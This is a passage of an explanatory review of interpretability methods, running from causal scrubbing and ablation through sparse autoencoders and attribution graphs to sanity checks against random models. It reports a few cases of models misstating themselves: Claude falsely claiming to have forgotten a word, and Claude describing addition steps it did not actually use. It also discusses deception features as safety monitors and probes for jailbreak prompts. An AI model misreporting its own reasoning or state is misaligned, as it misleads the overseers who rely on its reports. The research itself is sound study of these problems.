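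Redwood's team first tested their existing explanation of how a small transformer decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. They made three claims about which heads supplied the answer and what those heads depended on. Testing the first and second claims together preserved 88% of the model's performance, and testing the first and third preserved 84%, but testing all three preserved only 72%. More specific explanations permit more replacements, so they have more chances to fail.

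The 72% score makes the result sound better than it was. On Redwood's scale, 100% was the original model's error and 0% was its error when the correct answers were shuffled, which was enormous because the model was so confident. A score of 72% meant an error of 1.22, while a program that ignored the brackets and always gave the same probability would have had an error of about 0.57.

In *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, the team then tested the standard account of induction heads in a two-layer model without MLPs. An attention head compares a query from the current position with keys from earlier positions, then copies values from the positions that match. In the standard account, the queries and values come directly from the tokens, and the keys come from a previous-token head. When the team replaced the outputs of the model's two induction heads with outputs from unrelated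 text, the error rose from 0.160 to 0.213. The table shows how much of this increase each explanation avoided, for its claims about queries, keys and values separately and then together.

| Explanation | Query | Key | Value | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the average behaviour of the other first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Lets queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
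| Treats heads that attend to copies of the current token as attending to the token itself | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The standard account was partly right, since its parts preserved between half and nine-tenths of the performance when tested separately. But it left out several sources of information that the heads used. Some of the researchers who wrote the original induction-heads paper had guessed the 35% figure fairly accurately before they were told it, so specialists already knew the account was incomplete.

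Causal scrubbing cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. An explanation can score too high if it leaves out attention heads that work against the behaviour, such as the negative name movers. Errors can also cancel out if the replacements help on some inputs and hurt on others.

Few researchers adopted causal scrubbing. Buck Shlegeris, one of its inventors, later gave several reasons in a review under the original post. He wrote that the method was fairly annoying to implement and that "it makes your explanations look bad (IMO because they actually are unimpressive)". He also thought interpretability researchers weren't very interested in checking whether their explanations were faithful. Another commenter replied that people had used it successfully on small models, and that the explanation of modular addition had held up quite well.

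A few months after publication, Shlegeris wrote that he did not know whether a score such as 50% meant that an explanation was mostly right or basically wrong. By then Redwood's researchers were losing confidence in interpretability, and they soon abandoned it. Shlegeris concluded that faithful explanations of realistic models were out of reach and that researchers should judge their methods by their performance on practical tasks.

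### When ablation gives the wrong impression

The backup name movers show how ablation can make an important component look unimportant. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the gap shrank by only 5%, because other heads took over. They suggested that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so might lead it to develop backups. But in 2023 McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation in models trained without dropout.

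*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* reports that models partly compensate for ablated components on ordinary text as well as specially built prompts, though the repair is imperfect and noisy. Some of the repair doesn't involve a spare mechanism. Transformers rescale the residual stream before using it, so if an ablation shrinks the stream, the rescaling amplifies what remains. This may account for about 30% of the repair. In other cases, MLP neurons that normally erase part of a head's output have less to erase once the head is ablated. A small effect after ablation therefore doesn't prove that a component was doing little.

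Ablation can also lead researchers to misread what a component does. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested methods from brain research on a simulated MOS 6502, the chip in several early home computers. They disabled its roughly 3,500 transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Some transistors were necessary for only one game. Because the chip's design is known, we can tell that these transistors perform small steps in basic operations such as addition, which the games happen to use differently. A neuroscientist with only the ablation results might have concluded that some of them were specialised for Donkey Kong.

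Circuit researchers can read weights and attention patterns as well as ablate components, but they can still give a component too narrow a name if they study it on only one task. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall and colleagues (2023) examined one of the two negative name movers on general text. They found that the head mainly lowers the score of any token that earlier layers already predict and that has appeared before in the text. Its suppression of names in IOI sentences is one example of this behaviour.

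### Finding a fact and editing it

In 2022, Meng and colleagues tried to find where a model stores a fact and change it there. Their paper, which Nanda credited with activation patching, used a variant of the technique called causal tracing. For a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", they added noise to the subject's embeddings so that the model no longer predicted "Seattle". They then restored the original activations piece by piece and recorded which ones brought the answer back. The results pointed to MLPs in the middle layers, and editing the weights of one such MLP made the model behave as if the fact had changed.

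In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase and colleagues (2023) tested whether edits work best at the layers with the strongest tracing effects, as they should if tracing finds where a fact is stored. They found almost no such relationship. Edits often succeeded at layers where tracing had shown little effect, and the choice of layer to edit predicted success far better than the tracing results did.

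One explanation is that several layers may contribute to an answer through the residual stream, and an edit at any of them could add enough to override the others. Causal tracing may therefore still describe how information travels through the model, but Meng and colleagues' successful edits were not good evidence that they had found where the model stored the facts.

### Patching a single direction

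When features are directions, researchers often want to patch one direction and leave the rest of a component's activation unchanged. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how such patching can mislead.

Suppose a component outputs two numbers. The first is 1 when a feature is present and −1 when it is absent, but no later part of the model uses it. The second is always 0 in normal runs, although later parts would respond if it changed. Copying the whole activation from a run with the feature into one without it changes (−1, 0) to (1, 0), which does not affect the output. But a researcher might patch only the diagonal direction, in which both numbers count equally. This patch takes the sum of the two numbers from (1, 0) and keeps their difference from (−1, 0), which gives (0, 1). The second number is no longer 0, so a normally dormant pathway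 changes the output, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the model uses the diagonal direction to represent the feature.

Makelov and colleagues found examples of this illusion in real models, including in the IOI task. In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that the definition of an illusion was too broad because it would also cover some reasonable explanations. They attributed the reported examples to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their interventions, but credited the original paper with advancing the field.

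The example with two numbers holds regardless of who is right about how common such cases are. Researchers can guard against being misled by such cases by also patching the whole component, and being suspicious of a direction that has a much larger effect than the component containing it. Geiger (2025) has since brought activation patching, causal scrubbing, causal tracing and several other methods under one theory, called causal abstraction, which makes it easier to say exactly what an intervention tests.

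### How reliable circuits are now

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested published circuits, including the one for IOI. They varied details that researchers often treat as minor, such as whether to ablate components or the connections between them, and whether to replace activations with averages or resampled values. The faithfulness scores changed considerably. A score of 87% therefore depends partly on the researcher's choices, and two circuits' scores are comparable only if researchers tested both circuits in the same way.

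Averaging can also hide failures. Wang and colleagues compared the circuit's average gap with the full model's. If the full model had a gap of 3 on each of two sentences and the circuit had gaps of 6 and 0, the circuit would appear perfectly faithful despite failing completely on the second sentence. ACDC avoids this problem by comparing the predictions for each prompt before averaging.

The choice of metric even affects how accurate the model itself appears. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for GPT-2 small on IOI, while Wang and colleagues reported 99.3%. They counted an answer as right if the correct name outscored the other name. A stricter rule, such as requiring the correct name to outscore every other word, would give a lower figure.

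These problems persist. According to Lan and colleagues, switching from scores to probabilities can change which components rank as most important. They also say that unusual corrupted prompts can push activations outside their normal range and create false effects. They want the field to agree on guidelines for checking such experiments and to record replications and negative results on a shared platform.

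Barez and colleagues write that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically accounts for 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour. They give no source for that range, so it is best read as the impression of experienced researchers. They recommend comparing every circuit with random sets of components of the same size, and repeating the analysis with different random seeds and paraphrased prompts. Shared benchmarks now make some of these comparisons easier, but they can't show which circuit is right when several fit equally well.

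Some newer methods use gradient descent to learn which connections to delete. These usually find smaller circuits, but the results can depend on training settings and chance. Others build a circuit for a single prompt, sometimes as an attribution graph made of sparse features, because the relevant computation may differ between prompts.

Researchers still often try out new ideas on IOI because the answer is a single token and they can compare their results with published ones. But the circuit is now so well known that it is less suitable for testing AI agents that do interpretability research. Haklay and colleagues reproduce an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit's main classes of heads and how they work together, but wrongly credits the discovery to Anthropic. An agent that appears to rediscover the circuit may therefore be repeating what it read in training, so a fair test needs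 an unpublished circuit.

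## Evidence from sparse autoencoders

Before researchers can patch or ablate parts of a model, they have to decide what the parts are. Attention heads and neurons are the obvious choice, but many seem to do several unrelated jobs. From 2023 to early 2025, the most popular alternative was to learn a new set of parts with a second network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

The idea goes back at least to the 1990s, when the vision researchers Bruno Olshausen and David Field described natural images as sums of a few patterns from a large learned set, and suggested that the visual cortex does something similar. Their work grew into a branch of machine learning called dictionary learning, where the "dictionary" is the learned set of patterns. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues point out in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) that Olshausen and Field treated neurons as the patterns in the dictionary,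 whereas interpretability researchers treat an artificial network's neurons as the data to be explained with the dictionary. Yun and colleagues applied dictionary learning to a transformer in 2021, and an interim report by Sharkey, Braun and Millidge then prompted others to try SAEs.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two parts. The encoder takes x, the list of activations at one point in the model, and calculates how active each feature is:

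fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

The decoder uses the active features to rebuild the original list as closely as it can:

x̂ = c + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + f_F(x)d_F

F is the number of features, and fᵢ(x) is the activation of feature i. The encoder calculates it in the same way as an ordinary neuron's activation, using the weights wᵢ and the constant bᵢ. The list dᵢ is the feature's direction, with its length fixed at 1. The list c is the same for every input, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts all the weights, directions and constants to reduce

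loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_F(x))

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty for using features, and λ sets its weight. Without this penalty, the SAE could use hundreds of features to reconstruct each activation, which would be no easier to interpret than the neurons. Researchers don't specify what any feature should mean, and training the SAE doesn't change the language model.

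A small example is a layer with two neurons and an SAE with three features, whose directions are (1, 0), (−0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8). The encoder's weights are these same numbers, the constants are zero and λ is 0.1.

| Activations x | Encoder totals | Feature activations | Reconstruction x̂ | Squared error | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−3, 4) | −3, 5, −1.4 | 0, 5, 0 | (−3, 4) | 0 | 0.5 |
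| (2, 4) | 2, 2, −4.4 | 2, 2, 0 | (0.8, 1.6) | 7.2 | 7.6 |

In the first row, both neurons are active, but a single feature with strength 5 accounts for both activations. Using a separate feature for each neuron would require strengths of 3 and 4 and raise the penalty from 0.5 to 0.7, so the penalty favours the single feature.

The second row is what the layer would contain if the first two features were both present with strength 5. They partly cancel each other, so the encoder gives each a strength of only 2. Like superposition, SAEs therefore depend on features seldom occurring together if their directions interfere.

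The penalty also pushes SAEs to underestimate how active features are, an effect researchers call shrinkage. If the SAE in the first row recorded 4.95 instead of 5, the error would rise by 0.0025 but the penalty would fall by 0.005, lowering the total that training minimizes.

### The first results, in 2023

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) first tried to train language models without polysemantic neurons. Even when they allowed only one neuron to be active at a time, which rules out superposition, the neurons still responded to unrelated things.

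They explained this with the example of a single neuron that is either on or off. Suppose four equally common features, A to D, never occur together, and each predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model must guess among three tokens the rest of the time, and its average error is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and its average error is ln 2, or about 0.69. The model predicts better with the polysemantic neuron, so training will favour it.

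The researchers then trained SAEs on 8 billion activation samples from a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. The SAEs' dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features. More powerful forms of dictionary learning exist, but Bricken and colleagues worried that these might recover features that the model itself could not extract from its activations.

Bricken and colleagues looked most closely at a dictionary of 4,096 features. One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens that activated the feature and 98% of those that activated it strongly. When the researchers held the feature at its highest observed value, the model began to produce Arabic script. No single neuron matched this feature, but an SAE trained on a second transformer with different random starting weights found a very similar feature. The researchers acknowledge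 that they chose their detailed examples because these were easy to test.

"Towards Monosemanticity" reports interpretability scores for a random sample of features and neurons. One author scored them without knowing which were which, looking at weak activations as well as strong ones. The median feature scored 12 out of 14, and the median neuron scored 0. The researchers also gave Claude a written explanation of each feature or neuron and asked which tokens it would make more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%.

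Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, independently got similar results on two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. They scored explanations using OpenAI's method for labelling neurons, and SAE features scored higher than the alternatives they tried, including random directions and two standard statistical techniques, principal component analysis and independent component analysis. But the advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared in the last one. The scores were also modest. The first five features in one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19, where 1 would be perfect.

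Neither group's SAEs captured everything in the activations. In the one-layer model, replacing the MLP's activations with the reconstruction from the 4,096 features kept 79% of the MLP's contribution to predicting text, and the largest dictionary kept 94.5%. When Cunningham and colleagues made the same kind of replacement in one layer of Pythia-70M, its perplexity rose from 25 to 40, which is roughly the difference between picking from 25 equally likely tokens and picking from 40.

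These studies showed that an SAE can find directions that are easier to interpret than neurons and that affect the output in the expected way. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether networks are really made of features or whether features are just a convenient description, and they had found no satisfactory measure of whether an SAE was working. Many readers went further and took the studies to show that researchers had found the real units of a network's computation. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* said that Anthropic "claims to have gazed inside an AI and seen its soul". One of the post's main examples is a feature for God, which makes "bless", "forbid" and "-zilla" more likely as the next token.

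### Claude 3 Sonnet and the Golden Gate Bridge

In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues answered the objection that the method might work only on tiny models. They trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic's customers were then using. They took the activations from the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token.

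The best-known feature was active for descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for photographs of it, although the researchers had trained the SAE only on text. Another feature responded to mistakes in code. It was active for a misspelt variable name in Python, C and Scheme and for division by zero, but not for the same misspelling in an English sentence. When the researchers turned this feature up on correct code, Claude produced a false error message. When they turned it down on faulty code, Claude predicted the output the code would have produced without the mistake.

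Templeton and colleagues also found features connected with deception, flattery, scam emails and biological weapons. In one test, they asked Claude to forget a word. Claude claimed that it had, though a transformer can't forget a word that is still in its context. When they turned up a feature for inner conflict, or a different one for openness and honesty, Claude revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget it. They warned against concluding too much from the existence of such features, because a model that represents lying, for instance to understand a novel, isn't necessarily lying.

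Two days after the paper appeared, Anthropic opened a 24-hour public demonstration of a version of Claude with the bridge feature turned up. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* reports that the model told users who asked how to spend $10 to drive across the bridge and pay the toll, and that it answered a request for a love story with one about a car that couldn't wait to cross the bridge. Willison (2024), in a post on his software blog also titled *Golden Gate Claude*, called the demonstration "absurdly fun and weird" after the model suggested "Golden Gate" as a name for a pet pelican.

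Anthropic called the intervention "a precise, surgical change" and said it made the company more confident that it was beginning to understand language models. United Nations University's *Unveiling the Mind of Claude 3 Sonnet* went further, describing the research as "paving the way for more responsible and trustworthy AI technologies".

The demonstration shows that the direction has something to do with the bridge, but it shows much less about how Claude normally uses that direction. In the paper's version, the researchers set the feature to ten times the highest value they had observed, and Claude began to claim that it was the bridge. A direction may affect the output at that strength in ways that it doesn't in ordinary use. The demonstration also doesn't show that researchers need an SAE to find such a direction, since others had already steered models with directions found in simpler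 ways.

### What the dictionaries left out

Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that their dictionaries were incomplete. The SAEs left up to 35% of the variation in the activations unexplained. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the features were "dead", meaning they never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens. About 12 million features remained in use.

Claude could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them, even in the largest dictionary. Whether a concept had its own feature depended heavily on how often it appeared in the training text. A dictionary with N working features had about an even chance of including a concept that appeared slightly less than once in N tokens, so it would need around a billion working features to have that chance for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. The model may still represent a missing concept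 through a combination of broader ones. For example, features for "large city that isn't a capital" and "in New York State" together identify New York City.

Larger dictionaries also split features that smaller ones treat as one. The smallest of the three SAEs had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven. Bricken and colleagues had already seen this splitting in the one-layer model, where one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, became three in a larger dictionary. One of the three responded mainly to letters and another mainly to digits. The third seemed arbitrary until the researchers decoded the strings that activated it and found ordinary text.

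That third feature suggests that splitting can reveal real distinctions. Bricken and colleagues guessed that a large enough dictionary would capture an ideal set of features, which smaller dictionaries summarise. But if features split indefinitely, the number of features in a model depends on the dictionary size the researcher chose. Cunningham and colleagues found no natural stopping point when they varied the sparsity penalty, which they took as some evidence against a single correct way to divide up the activations.

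Safety monitoring also requires knowing how often a feature misses its concept, which is hard to measure. Templeton and colleagues could check fairly easily whether the Golden Gate Bridge was present when its feature fired strongly. It was much harder to check whether a feature fires every time its concept is present, because that requires an unbiased collection of texts about the concept. The second check matters most for a deception alarm, because a feature that misses half of all deception would be a poor alarm even if it never fired by mistake.

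Templeton and colleagues also thought that finding every feature in every layer would take far more computing than training the model had. They called this untenable without much more efficient methods.

### GPT-4 and Gemma Scope

In June 2024, Leo Gao and other OpenAI researchers published *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, in which they trained an SAE with 16 million features on activations from GPT-4. They replaced the sparsity penalty with a rule that keeps only a fixed number of the most active features for each token, which avoids shrinkage. Larger SAEs did better on most of their measures. But when they ran GPT-4 on the reconstructed activations, it predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute. The paper was strong evidence that researchers could train SAEs on one of the most capable models of the time, but not that they understood the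 model.

Without access to the models, few people outside the two companies could build on these results. That summer Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 SAEs for its open Gemma 2 models, with over 30 million features in total. The collection covered every layer of the two smaller models. Its main contribution was to let university researchers test SAEs without paying to train them. Some of the most damaging criticism of the method later came from such tests.

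### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An SAE identifies the features present in a model's activations at one point, but does not show how the model produced them or what it does with them next. Templeton and colleagues partly addressed this by ablating features. They gave Claude the text "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels" and measured which features made it prefer "sad" to "happy". The two most important were a feature for wanting to be alone and a feature for sadness. The most active features included less informative ones, such as a feature for the word "be" in "want to be". But all of these features came from one layer, so the researchers could not see how one led to another.

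Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda proposed a solution in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024). A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of reproducing a single set of activations. It can therefore replace the MLP and approximate its calculation with a few readable features.

In March 2025, Anthropic's researchers built on this in two papers, *Circuit Tracing* and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They used cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of every later MLP. This helps with features that a model builds up over several layers, which Templeton and colleagues had considered one of the deepest problems for SAEs. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

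To explain how the model responds to a particular prompt, the researchers replace its MLPs with the transcoder. They copy the attention patterns from the original run and add error terms that correct the transcoder's errors, so the output for this prompt is identical to the original model's. With the attention patterns fixed, each feature's effect on a later one is its activation multiplied by a constant. If a feature has an activation of 2 and the constant is 1.5, it adds 3 to the later feature's total before ReLU.

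The result is an attribution graph, a diagram with features as points and their effects on each other as arrows. The researchers delete the least important points and arrows and manually group features with similar meanings. Since the graph describes the substitute model, they test it by suppressing or adding the features in the original model and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

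For example, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph led from features for Dallas to features for Texas and then to "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

### Planning a rhyme and adding two numbers

In another case, Claude completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". The researchers found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before Claude began the second line, though they had expected it to look for a rhyme only at the end. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, Claude wrote a different line that ended in "habit", and when they added a feature for "green", it wrote a line that led naturally to "green". This is one of the field's most convincing results because the interventions show that the model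 had chosen a likely last word in advance and that this choice shaped the words before it. They don't show that it plans over longer stretches of text, or that it plans this way in every poem.

For 36 + 59, the graph showed two main paths. One estimated the size of the sum, and the other worked out its last digit from the final 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the school method of adding the last digits and carrying the one, which didn't match the calculation the researchers had found. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active in quite different texts, such as lists of references where the model had to predict a year from a journal's volume number.

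The researchers reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases were successes. Even in these cases, a graph shows only part of the mechanism. It leaves the error terms unexplained, and because the researchers copy the attention patterns from the original model, it doesn't show why a head attended to one word rather than another. Without the error terms, the best substitute for a smaller 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original only about half the time. A person needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words.

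The rhyming result is good evidence that language models can plan ahead, and the addition result is good evidence that they can misreport their reasoning. Neither shows how often this happens, though many people treat both as general findings about language models.

### Sparse autoencoders in late 2026

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) lost their dominant position in 2025, after they did badly in tests against simpler methods and DeepMind's team reported disappointing results on a practical task. Research on them has continued. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, cites studies that use SAEs to strengthen a model's refusals, remove knowledge, filter training data and retrieve documents. But *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that SAE features can have multiple hidden meanings and duplicate one another, which are among the problems SAEs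 were supposed to solve.

There are now far more SAEs to study than in 2024. Neuronpedia offers Alibaba's Qwen Scope and DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2, which contains SAEs and transcoders for the Gemma 3 models. It also has SAEs by independent researchers for Gemma 4, Olmo 3 and OpenAI's open model, gpt-oss. Visitors can search more than 50 million features and other directions. A team at Fudan University has extended circuit tracing to include attention, which Anthropic's original graphs left unexplained.

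Anthropic has meanwhile developed natural language autoencoders, which give the reader sentences instead of a list of active features. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic also introduced the Jacobian Lens and used it to look for a "global workspace" in language models.

Some alternatives that SAEs once seemed to have beaten have also returned. In November 2026, Neuronpedia added 8.6 million ordinary neurons from nine models, along with ICA Lens. ICA was the best of the rival methods that Cunningham and colleagues tested in 2023.

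## Tests against random models and simpler methods

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on almost any activations will produce some features, and a language model can usually write plausible labels for them. Researchers can test whether such results depend on what a network has learned by running the same method on a null model, a network that has learned nothing, for example because its weights are random. If the results look equally good there, they are little evidence of what the original network learned in training. Researchers can also compare the method with a baseline, a simpler existing method, on a task with known right answers. This shows whether the method is worth the extra effort, without requiring anyone to agree on what a feature is.

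### Saliency maps on networks with random weights

The SAE studies borrowed the null model from earlier research on images. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. At each stage they compared the saliency map for an image with the original. A map that explains the network's decision should change drastically, because the network can no longer classify images.

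The maps from the plain gradient, which measures how strongly each pixel affects the output, changed when layers were randomized, as did those from GradCAM. But Guided Backpropagation, a popular method that discards negative values as it works back through the network, gave almost the same map however many layers were random. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which outlines the shapes in a picture without any training. Such a map would outline a bird in the photograph whatever the network had learned, even though the outline looks like a sensible explanation for the label "bird".

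Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks could memorise the training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the digit's shape had determined the answer. If a method gives the same explanation for a network trained on CT scans with the correct diagnoses and one trained on the same scans with random diagnoses, it can't have explained how the scans relate to the correct diagnoses.

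Other methods gave mixed results. Some multiply the gradient by the pixel's value, so a black pixel with a value of zero gets a score of zero whatever the network does. In these maps the bird remained visible after many layers had been randomised, so someone who only looked at the pictures would have missed that the pattern of positive and negative scores had stopped matching the original almost immediately.

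*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that, for every tested method that leaves the gradients unmodified, the maps changed when the network's weights were randomised. It suggested that randomisation may simply make the gradients noisier. Failing the test is therefore a good reason not to use a method for debugging a network, but passing is much weaker evidence in a method's favour, since a map can change for reasons unrelated to the loss of what the network learned.

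### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same kind of test to SAEs. They used Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they trained SAEs on the finished model, on the model before training, and on versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. As a control, they also used a trained model in which they replaced token embeddings with random noise, drawn anew each time a token appeared.

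Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features from each SAE and had Llama 3.1 70B, a language model, write explanations of them. They then gave the model passages with some tokens marked, and it predicted from the explanation alone whether the marked tokens activated the feature. They scored these predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct example gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect prediction gives 1.

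In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. On several other common measures, such as how accurately the SAE reconstructed the activations, the random models were also closer to the trained one than to the control. The gap between trained and random versions was clearer in the smallest models. This fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, who could tell a trained one-layer transformer from a random one by such scores.

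A random transformer can produce readable features because its input is still readable text. The word "bridge" enters the model as the same list of numbers each time, and random weights scramble that list without erasing it, so an SAE can learn a feature for "bridge". Heap and colleagues showed with toy models that random networks can preserve such structure in their input, and may even strengthen it, but did not establish which effect explains their main result.

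Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the scores did not show. Features from random models tended to fire on only one or a few tokens, in both early and late layers. In trained models, features fired on a wider range of tokens in later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract properties. They call this a preliminary measure of abstractness, because a feature can fire on many tokens without being abstract.

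They conclude that a high average score doesn't show that an SAE has found learned computations. They don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models. The first version of the paper had a more provocative title, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and the January 2026 revision moved the emphasis from SAEs to the metrics. The experiments support the later title better. The experiments covered one family of models, and researchers can't use a random model to check whether a feature contributes to good predictions, because random models don't predict well.

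### Random directions and random seeds

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In one version, they fixed the features' directions at random values and trained only the rest. In another, they did the same with the encoder's weights, which largely determine when each feature fires. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the directions could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values (1 would mean no change).

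On Google's Gemma 2 2B, the randomised versions came close to ordinary SAEs on four standard tests. They scored 0.79 against 0.85 for reconstruction, 0.87 against 0.90 for the accuracy of written explanations, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting a concept with a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts.

The soft-frozen SAEs, however, are a weak null model because they can still learn a lot. A direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach 0.6 with a learned direction, while two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional residual stream typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, reconstruction dropped to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6. Detection with a single feature barely declined, and at one setting it matched the ordinary SAE at 0.70. They attribute this to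 the number of features, since among tens of thousands, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. The detection test is therefore the least informative of the four, while reconstruction and editing measure some of what an SAE learns.

They also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well even when the features it has learned are mostly wrong.

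Researchers have no list of a real model's true features to check an SAE against, but they can compare two SAEs with each other. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained SAEs that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights. SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on one MLP of Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30% of their features across seeds. The older design with a sparsity penalty was more consistent than TopK, although TopK had recovered the most true features in Korznikov and colleagues' experiment.

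If SAEs recovered the units a model computes with, the seed should make little difference. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE offers a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete and universal list of the model's features. The other 70% may still be real features, because a model may have many more features than the dictionary has room for, and each training run may find a different selection. So a researcher who finds no feature for deception in one SAE can't conclude that the model doesn't represent deception.

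### Detecting a known concept

The most thorough comparison with baselines was *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, which tested SAEs for probing. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) expected SAEs to help because a classifier that uses a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn spurious patterns than one that uses thousands of raw activations. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether ChatGPT wrote a text. For each task they picked the SAE features, usually 16 or 128, whose average activation differed most between the two answers, and trained a classifier on them. The baselines were five standard classifiers trained directly on the activations of Gemma 2 9B.

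With enough methods and tasks, SAE probes would do best on some tasks by chance. The researchers therefore chose a method for each task as a practitioner would, by picking the one that did best on validation data, and then scored it on separate test data. They did this once with SAE probes among the options and once without. In ordinary conditions, this procedure selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance was slightly lower when SAE probes were available.

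SAEs didn't help on average in harder conditions either, including as few as two training examples, very unequal numbers of positive and negative examples, and training data with up to half the labels flipped. The researchers also tested probes on data unlike the training data. One SAE feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the phrase was translated into French. This feature is much narrower than Claude's Golden Gate Bridge feature, which fired in several languages.

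A weak baseline can reverse a study's conclusion. Anthropic's researchers reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones on a single dataset, using activations from the whole text rather than just its last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues also used the whole text, SAE probes beat a last-token baseline on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%. They then gave the baseline the whole text too, through a simple attention mechanism, and the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the paper, the researchers called their results "substantially more negative" than those they had posted a few months earlier.

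In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result on a practical problem, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. Some of the prompts used new jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safety training. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, while probes built from SAE features did worse on the new jailbreaks, where the team had hoped they would do better. Linear probes also did worse when trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, which suggests that the SAE had lost relevant information. Partly because of these results, the team gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.

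DeepMind's researchers had good reason to hope for a better result, since DeepMind had released the Gemma Scope SAEs less than a year earlier. But the two studies are not independent, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both. Both studies tested whether SAEs improve a classifier when someone already has labelled examples of what it should detect, not whether SAEs help people understand a model.

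### Detection and steering in AxBench

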